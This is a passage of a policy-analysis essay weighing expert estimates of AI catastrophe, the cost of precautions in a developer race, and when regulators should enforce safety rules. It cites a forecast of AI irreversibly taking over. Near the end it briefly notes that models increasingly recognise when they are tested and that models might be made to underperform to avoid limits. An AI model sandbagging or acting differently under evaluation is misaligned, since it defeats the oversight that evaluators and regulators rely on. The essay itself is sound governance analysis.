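A rule that helps developers in the dilemma zone can hurt them in the innovation zone, so an authority needs to know roughly which zone the race is in. In the models, the zone depends on the accident probability with and without precautions, the speed advantage, the number of rivals, the length of the race and the outside harm. Nobody has measured most of these, and the best available figures come from experts' judgements and simulations based on those judgements.

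### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revised their own. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

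The experts answered once for a world in which companies and governments add no new precautions against AI risks, and once for a world in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the 24 risks.

| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
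| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend | 17% | 9% |

These figures can't be added together to give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the study did not ask about, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both of the first two. The experts may be more worried than most, because some volunteered and each rated only the risks they work on. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

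Other groups have considered larger disasters over longer periods. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses that survey for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 panel's forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

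| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date given | 5% (median), 16% (mean) |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mainly successful forecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

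The concerned experts' figure is more than 160 times the sceptics'. Past accuracy does not show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and successful forecasters did about equally well on 38 short-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the answers also depend on how questions are worded and who is recruited. At the Harvard event in the comparison above, the audience's average was about 50%.

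Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the researchers' question, and 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The narrow range adds little evidence, because the models were presumably trained on many of the same texts.

### The extra risk from skipping one precaution

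These figures are all overall chances of catastrophe, but a developer or regulator deciding on a precaution needs to know how much it would change that chance. Amodei makes a related point when he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

Gan's three-developer race is based on an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In that example, an 18-month race at full speed, starting once AI fully automates coding, carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors held every company to a risk limit.

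Suppose each company contributes equally to the danger and its precautions consist of ten equally useful steps. The chance of catastrophe then depends on how many companies take precautions and how many steps each one completes.

| Precautions taken | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
| One company takes one step | 74.3% | 0.7 |
| One company takes all ten steps | 66.5% | 8.5 |
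| All three companies take all ten steps | 40% | 35 |

A company deciding whether to skip one step when nobody else is careful should therefore use 0.7 percentage points, not 75%. For a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, that is still an expected loss of about $70 billion.

The short race needs a different adjustment, because careful teams in it never have accidents. If careful teams sometimes do, p should be the proportion by which skipping precautions lowers the chance of avoiding one. In the Delphi study's figures for dangerous capabilities, that chance falls from 88% to 78.5%, a relative drop of about 11%, so p = 0.11. In the AI Futures Project's example, it falls from 60% to 25%, so p = 0.58. With s = 1.5 and no outside harm, the Delphi figures put the race in the innovation zone and the AI Futures Project's figures put it in the dilemma zone.

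Both comparisons assume a catastrophe would wipe out the developers' winnings, which it might not. They also cover precautions across the whole industry. The gap between 2% and 10% in the expert panel's forecasts is even less suitable, because it compares slow with rapid AI progress rather than careful with careless development.

### How much time precautions cost

No one has published a measurement of the speed advantage, so 1.5 is an illustration. Simulations of particular precautions give some idea of its size. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much several precautions would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers.

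The next table adds each delay to an 18-month race. The values of s are rough because the delays come from different simulations. The last row uses a one-year delay, which is about how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

| Precaution | Delay | Implied s | Care is better for both teams above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days | 1.005 | 0.005 |
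| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 4 weeks | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Halving the share of computing power used for capability research | 4.1 months | 1.23 | 0.19 |
| The same wait, but 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months | 1.19–1.28 | 0.16–0.22 |
| One-year slowdown | 12 months | 1.67 | 0.40 |

In Gan's model, halving the computing power devoted to research delays the company by only about four months. Progress depends on the square root of that computing power, so half the power gives about 71% of the speed. The company's total computing power also doubles every six months, which shortens the delay further.

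Skipping most of these precautions gives a speed advantage well below 1.5, so they are worth taking at lower risks than the earlier examples suggested. If two teams counted only their own payoffs, then at p = 0.11 they would do better with the 14-day wait than without it, but worse with the 90-day wait.

A precaution may also cost money without delaying development. In Gan's starting case, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51% with no delay, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the chance starts at 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

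These results are much less certain than the precise figures suggest. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%. Because the model assumes that safety research works well, it is better evidence about where the computing power should come from than about how much danger there is.

Even that answer depends on how companies now use their computing power. Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, it is better under the model to take extra safety computing from capability research, which does slow development. Anthropic estimates from one week's records that about 6% of its research computing went to safety.

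### Rivals, the length of the race and outside harm

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* names five best-resourced frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI teams at Google and Meta), while the AI Futures Project's example has three companies. With s = 1.5, the risk above which care spreads rises from 0.88 with three teams to 0.94 with five. New rivals could appear, since Epoch AI estimates that these five together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

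A company that is behind counts as a serious rival only if it could win by skipping precautions. The AI Futures Project puts China 4 to 8 months behind the United States. In an 18-month race, a developer six months behind would finish in month 24 at full speed. A careful leader that halved its research share would finish just after month 22 and win, but with s = 1.5 it would need 27 months and lose. Precautions that slow the leader less therefore reduce the number of rivals it has to worry about.

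Whether the race is short in Han and colleagues' sense depends on the size of the prize as well as how long the race lasts. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $4 billion a month. A prize of $1 trillion spread over 18 months is worth $56 billion a month, far more than its current income, so the race is short. A prize of $100 billion is worth less than $6 billion a month, so current income would matter too. Members of the AI Futures Project team disagree about when the 18 months might begin, and their median estimates range from 2027 to 2030.

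Outside harm is the least certain quantity. The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe includes both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, a million deaths equal a $10 trillion loss. For a prize of $1 trillion, outside harm in this one survey category could therefore be a tenth of the prize or ten times the prize.

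That range is wide enough to change the zone. If the precautions behind the Delphi figures for dangerous capabilities slow developers as much as a 90-day wait, s is 1.28 and two teams earn more by skipping them. But once outside harm exceeds about 0.8 of the prize, everyone together is better off if the teams take the precautions. A $100 billion loss is well below that level, and a million deaths is far above it.

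### Deciding without knowing the zone

A regulator can still compare the costs of two possible mistakes. Suppose s = 1.5 and the accident probability is either 0.6, in the dilemma zone, or 0.1, in the innovation zone. At 0.6, enforcing precautions raises the two teams' combined payoff from 0.6 to 1 per round, a gain of 0.4. At 0.1, it lowers their payoff from 1.35 to 1, a loss of 0.35. If q is the chance that the race is in the dilemma zone, enforcement is worthwhile when

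q × 0.4 > (1 − q) × 0.35, which means q > 47%.

When q is 47%, the average accident probability is 0.33, which is the welfare boundary. The two match because the gain from enforcement rises linearly with p, so the regulator needs to know only the average p, as long as the teams would be careless without a rule. This is a reason to look at the mean of experts' estimates as well as the median. In the survey of AI researchers, the mean was three times the median because a minority thought disaster was much more likely.

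If inspections cost 0.05 per round, enforcement is worthwhile only when the chance that the race is in the dilemma zone exceeds 53%. Harm to outsiders lowers that threshold by much more than the inspection cost raises it.

| Outside harm | Effect of enforcement at p = 0.6 | Effect of enforcement at p = 0.1 | Enforce if the chance of p = 0.6 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.40 | −0.35 | 47% |
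| Half the prize | +0.85 | −0.275 | 24% |
| 1 prize | +1.30 | −0.20 | 13% |
| 2 prizes | +2.20 | −0.05 | 2% |
| 10 prizes | +9.40 | +1.15 | Always worthwhile |

Once the outside harm exceeds about 2.3 times the value of the prize, even p = 0.1 is in the dilemma zone, so the regulator doesn't need to know which of the two probabilities is right. If the harm is ten times the prize, the welfare boundary falls to 0.03.

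### Waiting for evidence

The regulator could also wait to find out whether p is 0.6 or 0.1, but the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as Collingridge's dilemma, makes this difficult. People can change a new technology easily, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave society unprotected.

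How long a regulator should wait to learn p depends on the outside harm. Suppose p = 0.6 and p = 0.1 are equally likely, and a rule's benefit shrinks in proportion to how much of the race is over. With no outside harm, enforcing immediately is worth only 0.025 per round on average, while enforcing only when p is 0.6 would be worth 0.2 if the regulator already knew p. In an 18-month race, the regulator should therefore wait if it will learn p within about 16 months. If the outside harm equals one prize, the values rise to 0.55 for enforcing immediately and 0.65 for enforcing only when p is 0.6, and waiting is better only if the regulator will learn p within about three months.

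Governments rarely act that fast. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and that California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. That gap is almost twice as long as the 18-month race. A government can move faster with powers it already has. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, but the models were already public.

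Lawmakers can avoid some of the delay by passing in advance a rule that takes effect only when a specified warning sign appears. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes this for AI that automates AI research. If the research crossed a specified risk threshold, companies would have a reason to move computing power and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. The AI Futures Project would let regulators adjust limits as they measured AI's capabilities. It suggests companies could start by devoting 5% of their computing power to published safety research and perhaps raise that to 25% later.

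The value of such a rule depends on how accurate its warning sign is. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1, and a test raises an alarm 80% of the time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second. With no outside harm, enforcing only after an alarm is worth an average of 0.125 per round, five times as much as always enforcing. With outside harm equal to one prize, it is worth 0.50, slightly less than the 0.55 from always enforcing, because each dangerous case the test misses now does more harm. With the same outside harm, a more sensitive test that caught 95% of dangerous cases but raised a false alarm in half of the safe ones would be worth about 0.57.

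Where outsiders could suffer badly, a warning threshold should be low enough to cause quite a few false alarms. Another reason to set a low threshold for AI is that tests may miss dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The AI Futures Project also expects that companies might make their models underperform to avoid stricter limits, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

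Regulators can also enforce precautions first and relax them if the evidence is reassuring. If the harm to outsiders equals the value of one prize, this yields 0.55 per round while regulators are learning and 0.65 afterwards, so it beats waiting for the evidence, however long that takes. It works only if regulators can later relax the rule, and companies that the rule protects from competition may lobby to keep it. An expiry date would help, because the rule would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it based on the evidence.

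### The case against acting on such uncertain figures

Sceptics can object that these calculations give precise answers from numbers that are little better than guesses. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not real-world frequencies. They also didn't ask which precautions would work or what they would cost, and a regulator needs to know both before requiring any of them.

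A large enough outside harm can also justify almost any rule. If the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% were all extra risk from skipping precautions, and s = 1.5, the precautions would still be worthwhile for any harm above about 277 prizes, or $277 trillion for a $1 trillion prize. At $10 million a life, the harm from human extinction would be several hundred times that. If a calculation recommends enforcement even at the sceptics' figure, the evidence about probability barely affects the result.

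The break-even rule also assumes that precautions eliminate accidents. If enforced precautions only halved the accident probability, enforcement would raise the teams' payoff by only 0.1 at p = 0.6 and lower it by 0.4 at p = 0.1. Without outside harm, enforcement would then be worthwhile only if the chance of being in the dilemma zone exceeded 80%, instead of 47%.

These are good reasons to demand evidence that a particular precaution works, but weaker reasons to require no precautions at all, because leaving developers alone also relies on an estimate. With s = 1.5, leaving them alone is better for everyone only if the extra risk is very small, or if it averages below 33% and outsiders would suffer almost no harm. If the harm to outsiders were ten times the value of the prize, enforcing precautions that only halve the risk would still be worthwhile at p = 0.1.

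Gan tests 13 possibilities for how safety research might work and asks how much a regulator would lose by fixing a company's division of computing power before knowing which was true. In the ten where safety research does not also make AI more capable, the chance of catastrophe is within 0.3 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same kind of rule. Where it does, the gap can reach about six points at the main budget, even if customers can use all the computing power that the research later frees. For this kind of rule, a regulator would therefore benefit more from finding out whether safety research also makes AI more capable than from a better estimate of how productive that research is.
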